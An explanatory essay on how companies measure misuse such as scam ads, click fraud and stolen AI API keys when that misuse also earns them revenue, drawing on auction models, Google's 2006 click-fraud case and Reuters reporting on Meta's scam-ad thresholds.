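# Can AI companies measure misuse honestly when misuse also brings in revenue?

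## How a misuse figure is made

Misuse means using a product to harm other people or in ways that break the provider's rules. Common examples are fraud, hacking and making sexual images of people without their consent. Social networks have published statistics about misuse for years, and AI companies have begun to do the same. These statistics are harm metrics, numbers meant to show how much harm occurs on or through a product. The same companies report revenue metrics, the numbers that investors or customers pay for, such as sales, active users, ad clicks or time spent. Some events count toward both kinds of metric, so a company that measures them has a financial reason to find less harm.

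In April 2025, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, noted that an account in the name of Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 worth of ads for cryptocurrency scams. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters quote an internal document on the case: "Current policies would not flag this account!" Meta says that it removed the ads for other reasons. Meta earned revenue from the ads, and anyone who believed them stood to lose money. A count of violations of the scam policy would not have included the account.

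### From a rule to a published number

To produce a misuse figure, a company writes a rule, detects possible violations, sets a threshold, counts the cases that meet it, divides that count by a total and publishes the result.

A company's policies determine what it can count as misuse. After police in Singapore gave Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23% broke the company's policies. The others, according to a Meta presentation that Reuters reporters saw, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Even a flawless detector of policy violations would have missed 77% of the examples.

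A company can wait for users to report possible misuse. These reports are incomplete, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes the approach of the image-sharing site Pinterest, because people under-report many harms and some users do not report content they were looking for. Software can instead check every item. On one large social network, hundreds of classifiers (programs that sort items into categories), one for each group of policies, score every post between 0 and 1, according to *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020).

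The threshold is the score above which the company treats a case as a violation. Meta, for instance, banned advertisers only when its systems put the likelihood of fraud at 95% or more. Two measures describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of truly harmful cases that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful. The terms are easy to get wrong. Meta's *Precision*, a page that explains the measure to the public, gives an example with a precision of 98% to 99% but describes 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 items as "incorrectly identified as violating". By the definition, those items were correctly identified.

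A company measuring misuse must choose a unit, such as an ad, an advertiser, a conversation or an account, and decide whether to count what it found or what it acted on. The number of accounts banned or items removed is an enforcement count. It measures the company's own activity, so it can rise because misuse grew, because the company lowered its threshold for acting or because it hired more reviewers.

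Division by a total gives prevalence:

prevalence = harmful activity ÷ all activity

Facebook (2019) compared prevalence to the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Meta's *Prevalence* measures activity in views, so a prevalence of 0.20% means 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content. The measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views and leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct.

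Using a different total, such as messages instead of users, can change a percentage greatly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. (These figures measure distress, not misuse, but the arithmetic is the same.) For suicide, the estimates were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but the criteria also differed. The user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts.

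A company may publish only part of what it knows. Pinterest estimates prevalence every day but keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so Dobi and colleagues report their results mostly in relative terms. For violations too rare to estimate precisely, Meta gives an upper limit, such as "no more than 4" views in 10,000. The method can also change between releases. Meta announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI tools to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. If the figures then change, some of the change may be due to the new tools.

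### One month, three figures

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 conversations in a month and 5,000 of them are misuse. The company's detector has a recall of 40%, so it catches 2,000 of the 5,000. Its precision is 80%, so those 2,000 are 80% of the 2,500 conversations it flags. The other 500 flagged conversations are innocent, and the detector misses 3,000 cases of misuse.

The company can say that it flagged 2,500 conversations. It can say that it flagged 0.25% of all conversations (2,500 ÷ 1,000,000), and plenty of readers will take that for the rate of misuse. The prevalence is in fact 0.5% (5,000 ÷ 1,000,000). All three numbers are correct for the same month, but the company cannot get the third from its count of flags alone. The general relation is:

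share flagged = prevalence × recall ÷ precision

Here that is 0.5% × 0.40 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25%. Recall and precision both depend on the threshold, and changing it usually raises one and lowers the other. The table below keeps the 5,000 cases of misuse fixed and varies only the threshold. The middle row shows the detector just described, and the values in the other two rows are invented for illustration.

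| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Flagged | Misuse caught | Misuse missed | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18% | 90% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,100 | 0.10% |
| Middle | 40% | 80% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0.25% |
| Low | 80% | 40% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% |

A company that moved from the middle threshold to the high one could report a 60% fall in flagged conversations even though its users' behavior hadn't changed. It would also have a good reason for the move, because it would flag 100 innocent conversations a month instead of 500.

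Measurement errors can also make misuse look more common than it is. With the low threshold, the share flagged is twice the true prevalence because most of the flags are false alarms. This happens easily when the harm is rare. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of activity is harmful and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless activity, about half of all flags are false. OpenAI gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct for them, but companies seldom have to disclose those rates.

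A random sample lets a company estimate prevalence without depending on the detector. If reviewers read 10,000 of the million conversations, chosen at random, they should find about 50 cases of misuse. Assuming they make no mistakes, the company could then put prevalence between roughly 0.36% and 0.64% with 95% confidence. Rarer harms need larger samples, which cost more. Pinterest keeps the cost down by sampling risky and widely viewed items more often, then weighting each one to offset its higher chance of selection. A large language model labels the sampled items, and specialists check its decisions against their own.

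Recall takes more work to measure than precision. To measure precision, the company rereads a sample of the conversations it flagged. To measure recall, it also has to look for misuse in the 997,500 conversations it did not flag, where a random sample of 1,000 would contain about three cases.

The share of known cases that a company's own systems found can easily be mistaken for recall. Facebook (2021) reported that its systems had found more than 97% of the hate speech it removed, up from 23.6% when it began reporting, but warned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". In the example, if users reported 60 cases that the detector had missed, the company would know of 2,060 cases. Its detector would have found 97% of those, but its recall would still be 40%.

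### Four ways harm becomes revenue

In the simplest case, the wrongdoer pays the company directly. Which?'s *Leaked Meta documents predicted 10% of its revenue came from scam ads* cites the research firm Fenimore Harper on an investment scam that used deepfakes, or AI-made likenesses, of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister. The scammers spent more than £21,000 on over 250 Meta ads in one month. The victims who hand over their savings don't pay Meta for the ads, so they have no payment to withhold, and the scammers have no reason to complain. Pressure has to come from someone else, such as the state whose lawsuit Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*.

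In other cases the company bills a customer for fake or unauthorised activity. In click fraud, the classic form, someone with no interest in the product clicks on a paid ad to cost the advertiser money or to earn money for the website that carries it. AI services face a similar problem when someone steals an API key, the code that gives a customer's software access to a model and identifies the account to charge. In February 2026 someone used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models to run up $82,314 in charges over two days, according to a developer at the three-person Mexican startup that got the bill. Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky-high AI costs for startup* puts the startup's normal spending at about $180 a month, so the charges equalled about 38 years of ordinary use.

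Here the victim is the customer, who can stop paying once they notice, though that may take some time. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, responded to cases in which thieves ran up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone discovered them. Customers may also struggle to get their money back. A developer in The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* lost $10,138 within minutes, despite spending caps he said he had in place, and Google had refused him a refund at the time of the story. Still, a customer in this position has a strong motive to demand an accurate count and some means of pressing for one, which the victim of a scam ad mostly lacks.

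Stolen access does not always produce a sale. Thieves used $600,000 worth of credits through a key that belonged to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but METR was not paying for the credits (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*).

Fake accounts benefit a company less directly, by inflating the user numbers that advertisers and investors rely on. This hurts both groups, since part of the audience they are paying for does not exist. They can take their money elsewhere, but they first need grounds to doubt the count, which comes from the company. Meta estimates the share of fake accounts on Facebook by sampling monthly active users and labelling each one as fake or not. Every account it labels as fake is one fewer that it can present to advertisers as a person.

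Finally, harmful use can raise engagement, the time and attention that people give to a product. The Decoder wrote that a "sticky" chatbot, one to which users feel emotionally attached, can bring OpenAI more engagement and commercial success. The person harmed is the user, who may also be a subscriber and may not want to cancel after coming to prefer the chatbot to other people. OpenAI measured this harm despite the incentive to ignore it. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment, and said that an update had cut undesirable responses in this area by about 80%. Both figures are OpenAI's own estimates under its own definitions.

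### Three causes of a low figure

Suppose the company in the example publishes a misuse rate of 0.1% when the true rate is 0.5%. It may have lied, publishing 0.1% after its staff measured 0.5%. It may have chosen a convenient definition of misuse, such as the share of conversations flagged at the high threshold, in which case each number behind the claim would be accurate. Or it may have failed to look for misuse, either by never sampling the conversations its detector did not flag or by leaving complaints unanswered. Meta's own staff estimated that in 2023 the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports of scam messages.

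Real cases are harder to classify. Those reports, about 100,000 a week, concerned fraudsters who had messaged users, and Meta's prevalence figures leave out private conversations. Meta may have excluded them to respect privacy, because the limit was convenient, or because it failed to look, and more than one of these could be true.

Nobody can tell from a low figure alone whether the company lied, chose a convenient definition, did not look, or really had little misuse. A higher estimate in the company's internal files would point to lying, and a dated record of changes to the rule or the threshold would help to expose a convenient definition. A company that did not look may have no higher estimate, so an investigator would have to ask what it sampled and how much it spent on the search.

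## Why a search engine can profit from fraud it fails to detect

A search engine that sells ads by the click has to check for fraud in the same clicks that it bills for. An advertiser picks a keyword, such as "tax return", and sets a maximum price per click and a maximum daily spend. When someone searches for that keyword, the engine shows the ad and charges the advertiser only if the person clicks. Google adopted this pay-per-click system in February 2002. In March 2003 it also began placing ads on other people's websites and sharing the revenue with the owners, according to *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report*, Tuzhilin's 2006 review of the company's defences against click fraud.

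Click fraud is inflationary when a website's owner commits it to earn money from ads, and competitive when an advertiser commits it to use up a rival's budget. The search engine earns money from every fraudulent click of either kind that it fails to detect. Under competitive fraud, an accounting firm that pays $10 a click and spends at most $100 a day drops out of the results after ten clicks, and the next bidder can move up without raising its bid. Tuzhilin considered inflationary fraud the more serious problem for Google.

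### An auction with two bidders

In *Click Fraud* (2009), Wilbur and Zhu worked out when a search engine gains from letting fraudulent clicks through. Their model has one search engine, one ad slot and two advertisers. Each advertiser bids an amount per click, and the higher bidder gets the slot at the lower bidder's price (a second-price auction). Because an advertiser's bid decides only whether it wins, not what it pays, its best bid is what a click is worth to it. The winner then caps the number of clicks it will pay for, which amounts to setting a budget. If it reaches the cap, the loser takes over the slot at a price that the model sets to zero.

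Suppose 1,000 customers click on the ad, and each click is worth $1.50 to one advertiser and $1.00 to the other. The first bids $1.50, wins and pays the other's bid of $1.00 a click, so the engine earns $1,000 and the winner makes $500. Now suppose website owners add fraudulent clicks, and both advertisers know these will make up 10% of the total. The engine now bills about 1,111 clicks for the same 1,000 customers. The average click is worth 10% less, so the bids fall to $1.35 and $0.90. The winner pays $0.90 a click, so the engine still earns about $1,000 and the winner still makes about $500.

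The result holds for any known amount of fraud. Let n be the number of real clicks, r the number of fraudulent ones, and V the value to the losing bidder of holding the slot all month. The loser bids V ÷ (n + r), and the winner pays that price n + r times:

revenue = (n + r) × V ÷ (n + r) = V

The fraud cancels out. The engine can even come out behind, if it ends up paying website owners more for the extra clicks.

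### When advertisers cannot predict the fraud

Advertisers rarely know the fraud rate in advance, and Wilbur and Zhu show that this uncertainty can raise or lower the search engine's revenue. In an invented example, an ad gets 1,000 clicks, all real, in three months out of four. In the remaining month, which comes at random, fraud doubles the count to 2,000. If each real click is worth $1.00 to the losing bidder, and both advertisers could tell which month had fraud, they would halve their bids that month and the engine would earn $1,000 every month.

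Two firms might compete closely for a keyword, each valuing a customer at $1.00. The winner caps its clicks at 1,000, because in a bad month half the clicks are fake and the average click is worth only $0.50, less than the price. In such a month, its budget runs out after it has reached half the customers, and the losing firm gets the other half for free. This makes losing more attractive, so both firms lower their bids to $0.75, the price at which winning and losing are equally profitable. On average, the winner then pays $750 for customers worth $875, and the loser gets customers worth $125 for free. The search engine earns $750 a month, a quarter less than it would if the firms could predict the fraud.

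Now suppose one firm values a customer at $3.00 and the other still at $1.00. The stronger firm never needs a cap, because even in a bad month an average click is worth $1.50 to it, well above the price. That leaves no clicks for its rival. The rival bids $0.875 a click, which is what the slot would be worth to it if it won and capped its clicks at 1,000. The stronger firm pays that price on every click, so it spends $875 in a good month and $1,750 in a bad one. On average the engine earns about $1,094, and the extra $94 comes out of the stronger firm's profit.

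Whether the engine profits from undetected fraud therefore depends on how competitive the bidding for the keyword is. Wilbur and Zhu expect bidding to be close for generic keywords, such as "hotel", and lopsided for branded ones, such as the name of a hotel chain, which is worth far more to the chain than to anyone else. An engine that cared only about profit would try hard to detect fraud on generic keywords but might tolerate some on branded ones.

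Competitive click fraud makes it harder for advertisers to protect themselves. A low spending cap limits what a firm can lose to fraudulent websites, but also lets a rival exhaust the firm's budget more easily. Here too, the engine's revenue can rise or fall. Wilbur and Zhu find that it can rise even when both advertisers know the fraud rate, if the engine ranks ads by the bid multiplied by the number of clicks, roughly as Google did in its early years.

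Advertisers cannot see which keywords a search engine polices well, and an engine that polices all of them well has trouble proving it. Wilbur and Zhu therefore proposed that a neutral body inspect the engines' detection methods in confidence. They compared it to Nielsen, whose audience figures both television networks and advertisers use. They doubted that competition between engines would solve this problem, since an advertiser that makes money on each click will probably buy from all of them. Their analysis is theoretical, and they had no evidence that any engine neglected branded keywords. Their model also leaves out auctions with several slots.

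### Google in 2006

At Stanford in March 2006, Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had made much the same argument about known fraud. He said advertisers would notice the bad clicks and pay less, so the system was "self-correcting", and "there is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen". After a blogger quoted the remark, Google replied in *"Let click fraud happen"?* (Ghosemajumder, 2006) that Schmidt had been answering hypothetically. Schmidt had gone on to call click fraud "a bad thing" and to say that Google tries to eliminate it, partly because it creates problems "before the advertiser sees it".

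In the model, the correction is complete only when advertisers know how much fraud to expect. Until then, some of them overpay. Google's finance chief, George Reyes, sounded more worried than Schmidt. Wilbur and Zhu quote him as saying that "something has to be done" because click fraud potentially threatened the business model.

By then Google was settling a lawsuit over the problem. Lane's Gifts and Collectibles, a Texarkana company, had sued it in Arkansas in 2005. *Lane's Gifts v. Google* (Wong, 2006) gives Google's account of the terms. Advertisers could normally claim only for invalid clicks from the previous 60 days, but the settlement let them claim for clicks going back to 2002. They would receive credits toward new Google ads, which together with the lawyers' fees could not exceed $90 million.

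A judge approved the deal that July over more than 70 objections, some from small companies that said they lacked the resources to prove their losses. Google admitted no liability, and 19 of its 20 largest advertisers had agreed to the settlement. The lawyers' $30 million was the only cash paid. The Associated Press, in *Google settles 'click' fraud suit for $90 million* (2006), put the credits at $3.80 for every $1,000 that advertisers had spent. That is roughly the $60 million left after the lawyers' fees divided by the $15.7 billion that the ads had brought in, so the 0.38% is not a fraud rate.

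Tuzhilin, a professor of information systems at New York University, assessed whether Google's efforts against invalid clicks were reasonable. He visited the company three times, interviewed more than a dozen of its staff and read internal documents. He found that invalid clicks were hard to define, because whether a click is invalid often depends on what the person wanted, which software cannot observe. Google therefore had to rely on working rules. If it published those rules, fraudsters would learn how to avoid them, but if it kept them secret, advertisers could not check or dispute their bills.

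Tuzhilin called this the "Fundamental Problem" of invalid clicks. He saw two partial solutions. Search engines could ask advertisers to trust them, or independent auditors could examine the click records. The first is awkward because search engines earn money from invalid clicks.

He also investigated who set the thresholds in Google's filters, since a higher threshold meant more clicks to bill. Engineers set them without input from the finance department or the business units, apart from one minor case involving an important customer and one serious case. Until March 2005, Google charged for both clicks when a user double-clicked on an ad, although the second click could not make a purchase more likely. Management discussed the cost before it dropped the charge, because the change would noticeably reduce Google's revenue. Google had in effect defined these worthless clicks as valid for three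 years, and Tuzhilin could not see why the change had taken so long.

Google had not measured how many invalid clicks its filters missed. Its staff said it was extremely difficult to get an unbiased sample of clicks they knew to be valid or invalid. Tuzhilin thought it was hard but possible. Google offered indirect evidence instead. For instance, older filters had already caught 97% to 98% of the clicks that one new filter flagged. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because filters that look for similar patterns may all miss the same clicks.

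Complaints had also risen sharply since late 2004, while refunds had not. Tuzhilin took this as a sign of better detection, but acknowledged that a stingier refund policy or more suspicious advertisers could have produced the same numbers. He concluded that Google's efforts were reasonable, but that the evidence was "simply not hard enough" for a scientist.

Tuzhilin argued that honesty was in Google's long-term financial interest, because Google gave up little revenue by crediting advertisers for invalid clicks compared with what it would lose if they stopped trusting it. But the risk of losing their trust gives Google less reason to catch fraud that they will never notice.

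Google also said that it discarded fewer than 10% of clicks before billing and cancelled the charge for fewer than 0.02% after advertisers complained, MediaPost reported. The 0.02% covers only complaints that Google upheld, so it omits fraudulent clicks that no advertiser noticed, much as Facebook's 97% omitted hate speech that nobody had found. Out-Law, a legal news service, nevertheless took it to mean that only two of every 10,000 billed clicks were fraudulent. The Click Fraud Network, a group of advertisers, agencies and search providers, estimated that 16.2% of paid clicks on search engines in the third quarter of 2007 may have been fraudulent. Tuzhilin had already dismissed the rates in the business press as "guesstimates at best". Advertisers therefore had little reliable information for setting their bids.

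### Later models

Mungamuru and Weis (2008) are more optimistic in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, a paper that Google lists among its research. In their model of publishers, ad networks and advertisers, the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. Much depends on whether advertisers can tell a strict network from a lax one, because if they can, the strict network can win their business. Wilbur and Zhu were pessimistic about competition partly because they thought advertisers couldn't tell the difference.

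Letting a third party settle disputed clicks may also improve detection. *Can Payment-per-Click Induce Improvements in Click Fraud Identification Technologies?* (Chen, Jacob and colleagues, 2015) studies the usual process, in which the company selling the ads classifies a click and the advertiser checks it with its own technology. If they disagree, the seller reviews the click again and has the final word. When that second review is expensive, pay-per-click pricing does not give either side enough reason to improve its technology. If a third party makes the final decision instead, both sides can gain from improving their technology.

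Detection also harms honest websites, because a stricter filter rejects more of their genuine traffic. In Chen, Kumar and Ray's model (*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, 2026), an ad network that tightens its filter may sometimes need to pay websites more. They also find that laws to reduce the number of malicious websites can fail to reduce fraud. Min Chen explains in George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* (2026) that the network may relax its detection when there are fewer fraudsters, and those who remain can then commit much more fraud. Chen advises advertisers to audit their results with third-party tools rather than rely solely on the networks' reports.

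Platforms outside advertising can have the same incentive. In the model of music streaming in *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026), artists can pay for fake listeners, and the platform keeps its usual share of each fake listener's subscription fee. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a marketplace that labels sellers as good or bad. When it mislabels more bad sellers as good, the share of good sellers falls, but the bad ones sell so much more that the marketplace's revenue rises. This only works up to a point, because the marketplace earns nothing if its labels are too inaccurate to sustain trade.

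*Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2022) finds that how a platform makes money affects how it moderates. In the paper's model, a platform removes extreme posts, which drives away some of the people who write them and attracts people who would rather not read them. A platform funded by advertising mainly wants more users. A platform funded by subscriptions also cares how much each user will pay, and people pay more for a more pleasant site. The paper finds that the ad-funded platform is more likely to moderate, but less strictly. The ad-funded platform also may not want better detection technology, because more accurate removal can shrink its audience, whereas the subscription platform always benefits. The model covers posts that readers dislike, such as hate speech, so it may not apply well to scams, which often appeal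 to the people they target.

### What buyers can infer from silence

A company might voluntarily publish an honest figure if its customers assumed the worst of any company that didn't. Economists call this argument "unravelling". Suppose four ad networks have fraud rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. Advertisers know the four rates but not which network has which, and each network can prove its own. If every network stays silent, advertisers assume each has the average rate, about 19%, so the networks at 5% and 10% would do better to publish. Advertisers then expect a silent network to have the average rate of the remaining two, 30%, so the network at 20% publishes too. Advertisers can then tell that the one still silent has the 40% rate.

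The argument fails if nobody can check the figures. The network at 40% can then publish 5% as easily as the honest one can, so advertisers learn nothing from either number and have no reason to penalize a network that publishes nothing. It also fails if advertisers don't know whether a network has measured its fraud, since a network that publishes nothing may not know its rate. Google had both problems in 2006, because it kept its methods secret, for a defensible reason, and had no error rates to publish. A company that expects bad results may prefer not to measure.

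An auditor who inspected the methods in confidence could check the figures without revealing anything to fraudsters, although an auditor whom the company chooses and pays may have reasons to be lenient. The auditor would have to examine how the company defines a valid click as well as its arithmetic. Google's old count of valid clicks, for example, could have been accurate under its own definition and still have included the second click of every double-click.

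### When the victim is not the customer

The correction Schmidt described works because the advertiser, the victim of click fraud, can bid less. It doesn't work for scam ads, because their victims don't bid for them, and the scammer who pays for the ad knows it is a scam and has no reason to bid less.

A scammer can also raise the price that honest advertisers pay. If a scammer bids $1.30 against the two firms in the earlier example, which bid $1.50 and $1.00 for a slot, the same firm wins but pays $1.30 a click instead of $1.00. The engine earns 30% more per click without showing the scam to anyone. Meta charged suspected scammers higher prices for ads, which could either deter them or earn Meta more from those who stayed.

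Most victims of AI misuse are probably in a similar position. Someone who loses money to a fraudster who wrote messages with a chatbot may never have paid the AI company anything. Customers billed for someone else's use of their stolen API key are an exception.

The market should therefore correct scam ads and most AI misuse less strongly than click fraud. This is an inference from models of advertising, which do not cover AI companies. Other pressures could make up some of the difference. For example, users who see too many scams may stop clicking on ads, and victims or governments may sue. But these pressures depend on people tracing the harm to the product, and someone who receives a fraudulent message usually cannot tell which company's model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it at all.

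## How Meta set its threshold for scam advertisers

In late 2024, Meta projected that 10.1% of its revenue for the year, or about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Reuters obtained internal documents containing the projection and reported on them in November and December 2025, in articles that The Pulitzer Prizes later republished. The documents are unusual because they contain both Meta's estimates of the harm and its reasoning about how much revenue it would give up to reduce that harm.

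Another estimate, from December 2024, covered only "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion of these a day, counting each showing separately. Meta earned about $7 billion a year from these ads, or roughly $1.28 per 1,000 showings.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the 10.1% "rough and overly-inclusive". He said Meta had later found the true number to be lower, because the estimate included many legitimate ads, but he declined to give it. In March 2026, reporters asked David Agranovich, Meta's director of global threat disruption, whether the company tracks its revenue from ads it later identifies as scams, according to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*. He gave no figure either, and said the estimate had included ads that "didn't actually violate our scam policies".

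Meta may well be right that 10.1% is too high. But the estimate also covered ads for illegal gambling and banned goods, so an ad could comply with Meta's scam policies and still belong in it. Those policies also leave out many scams. Without the corrected number, outsiders cannot tell whether the true share was 9% or 3%.

### A narrow rule and a high threshold

Meta's written policies did not cover most of the scams that police in Singapore reported, such as offers of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as large technology companies.

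In 2022 Meta also classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to focus on those that impersonated celebrities or big brands. According to one document, these ads could upset public figures and advertisers, and so threaten engagement and revenue. Meta therefore had a financial incentive to act against them, but someone who lost their savings to an unbranded investment scam had no comparable influence on its revenue.

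Suppose Meta's systems give each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being a fraud. Meta required 95% for a ban, so it bans none of them, even though about 800 are frauds if the scores are accurate. Banning all 1,000 would also shut out about 200 honest businesses. The table adds two more groups, also with invented numbers.

| Fraud score | Advertisers | Expected frauds | Banned at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
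| 97% | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| 20% | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total | 6,100 | 1,897 | 100 |

A company with these scores could estimate that it had about 1,900 fraudulent advertisers, but its bans would remove only 97 of them, or 5%. A large internal estimate alongside few bans therefore doesn't prove that Meta could identify most of the scammers. But a company can act on a suspected advertiser without banning it, such as by asking for identification or holding the ads until a person has checked them.

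Meta accepts more mistakes when it moderates ordinary posts. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, so eight or nine of every 100 actions are wrong. If Meta's scores for advertisers are accurate, a 95% threshold would produce at most five wrongful bans in 100. A ban is a harsher penalty than the removal of one post, which could justify the difference, but advertisers also pay Meta, unlike most people who post.

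Revenue can push a threshold up even if nobody intends to protect fraud. Suppose every advertiser, honest or not, pays a company R, and a fraudulent one costs it D in complaints, fines and lost trust. If the company bans an advertiser whose probability of fraud is p, it loses R and avoids an expected cost of p × D. The ban therefore pays only when

p > R ÷ D

If R is $1,000 and D is $1,053, the company should ban an advertiser at 95% certainty. If D is $2,000, it should ban at 50%. If the company also had to repay victims an average of $10,000 for each fraudulent advertiser, the first threshold would fall from 95% to about 9%. This illustration is not Meta's method, and it leaves out the resentment of honest businesses that lose their accounts, which would raise the threshold. Meta found in one analysis that rules in Europe and Britain making it liable for users' scam losses could cost it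 as much as $9.3 billion.

### Higher prices for suspected scammers

Advertisers compete for space on Meta's apps in an auction. From 2024, if an advertiser was likely a scammer but fell below the threshold for removal, Meta made it pay more to win, a policy it called "penalty bids". The higher price was meant to make scams less profitable and show them to fewer people.

Suppose ten suspected scammers spend $100 each, and the penalty raises that to $150 each for those who stay. If three leave, Meta's income from the group rises from $1,000 to $1,050. If four leave, it falls to $900, although other advertisers will buy some of the space they leave. *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (Uren, 2025) argued that the policy was just as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to deter scammers, since "a scammer's penalty is Meta's profit". Stone said that tests in the months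 after the change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. If those results are right, the penalty deterred some scammers, and Meta did not profit from it overall.

The policy still let Meta keep a customer it had good reason to distrust. In 2024, Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta responded by charging the company more. Meta said it later cut ties with the company but did not say when. Reuters visited the company's listed address and found that it did not exist.

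Penalty bids also require Meta to estimate how likely fraud is before an advertiser bids. Meta could presumably add up what it earns from advertisers at each level of suspicion, which makes it harder to understand why it has not published a corrected estimate.

### Strikes and user reports

Meta had to flag a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before it blocked the account, according to a 2024 document. Some bigger spenders, which Meta called "High Value Accounts", could collect more than 500 of these strikes without being blocked. The number of scam ads this allows depends on the share Meta catches. If Meta caught 40% of an advertiser's scam ads, a small advertiser could run about 20 before its eighth strike, and a large one about 1,250 before its 500th.

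In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most scam complaints from users that week. Reuters checked five accounts named in one report and found two still active more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

Meta's handling of complaints about scam messages was worse. In 2023 it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports and acted correctly on only about 4,000 a week. It aimed to dismiss no more than 75%, which would have raised that number to 25,000.

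In one case Reuters describes, someone hacked the Facebook account of a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter in October 2024 and used it to promote a cryptocurrency scam. The recruiter asked her friends to report the account, and she estimates Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month after the hack, a former army officer who had trusted the account told her he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues lost money before Meta took the account down. Meta declined to comment. The Office of Rep. Amo's *Letter to Meta on scam prevention* (2026), from members of the US House of Representatives, asks the company for its response rate to user complaints.

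### A limit on lost revenue

Under a limit set out in a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," and noted that the limit covered revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake as well as from scams. Stone said that the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager's message suggests that staff were expected to take the limit seriously, but they may have been able to get permission to exceed it.

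The $135 million limit covers six months, but the $16 billion that Uren compared it with covers a year. Over six months, the limit equals about 1.7% of the estimated revenue from scams and banned goods. It may have allowed more enforcement than that percentage implies, because when Meta blocks a scam ad, the next bidder pays for the space. If these replacement ads recovered 90% of the lost revenue, and the limit applied to the net loss, the team could have blocked $1.35 billion worth of ads.

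After a meeting with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of Meta's revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. The targets were 6% for 2026 and 5.8% for 2027. At Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, 5.8% would still be about $9.5 billion a year.

Staff also compared this income with the likely fines. In a document from November 2024, they wrote that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads that carried a higher legal risk, such as those impersonating a brand or public figure. They concluded that this sum almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. They also wrote that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy. Meta does tell investors that its efforts against illicit advertising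 "adversely affect our revenue".

### The crackdown in China

China bars its citizens from using Meta's social networks but lets businesses advertise on them to people abroad. Meta earned more than $18 billion from Chinese advertisers in 2024. It calculated that about 19% of this revenue, or more than $3 billion, came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team to deal with these ads, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

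Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck", according to one document. Meta then disbanded the team, lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in tests. By mid-2025, banned ads again made up about 16% of its revenue from China.

Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure. According to Meta, Zuckerberg told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters could not find out exactly what Zuckerberg had done, so it is unclear from the documents who closed the team or why. The documents do show that in February 2025, managers stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with those from the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this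 let Meta concentrate on the most serious risks to users worldwide.

Meta's sales system also made enforcement harder. Meta sold most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged one of their ads, the ad kept running until a person had reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts had in a month bought $28 million of ads that broke the rules, and that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies. Another replied that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total, but first checked whether colleagues working on ad growth would object. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

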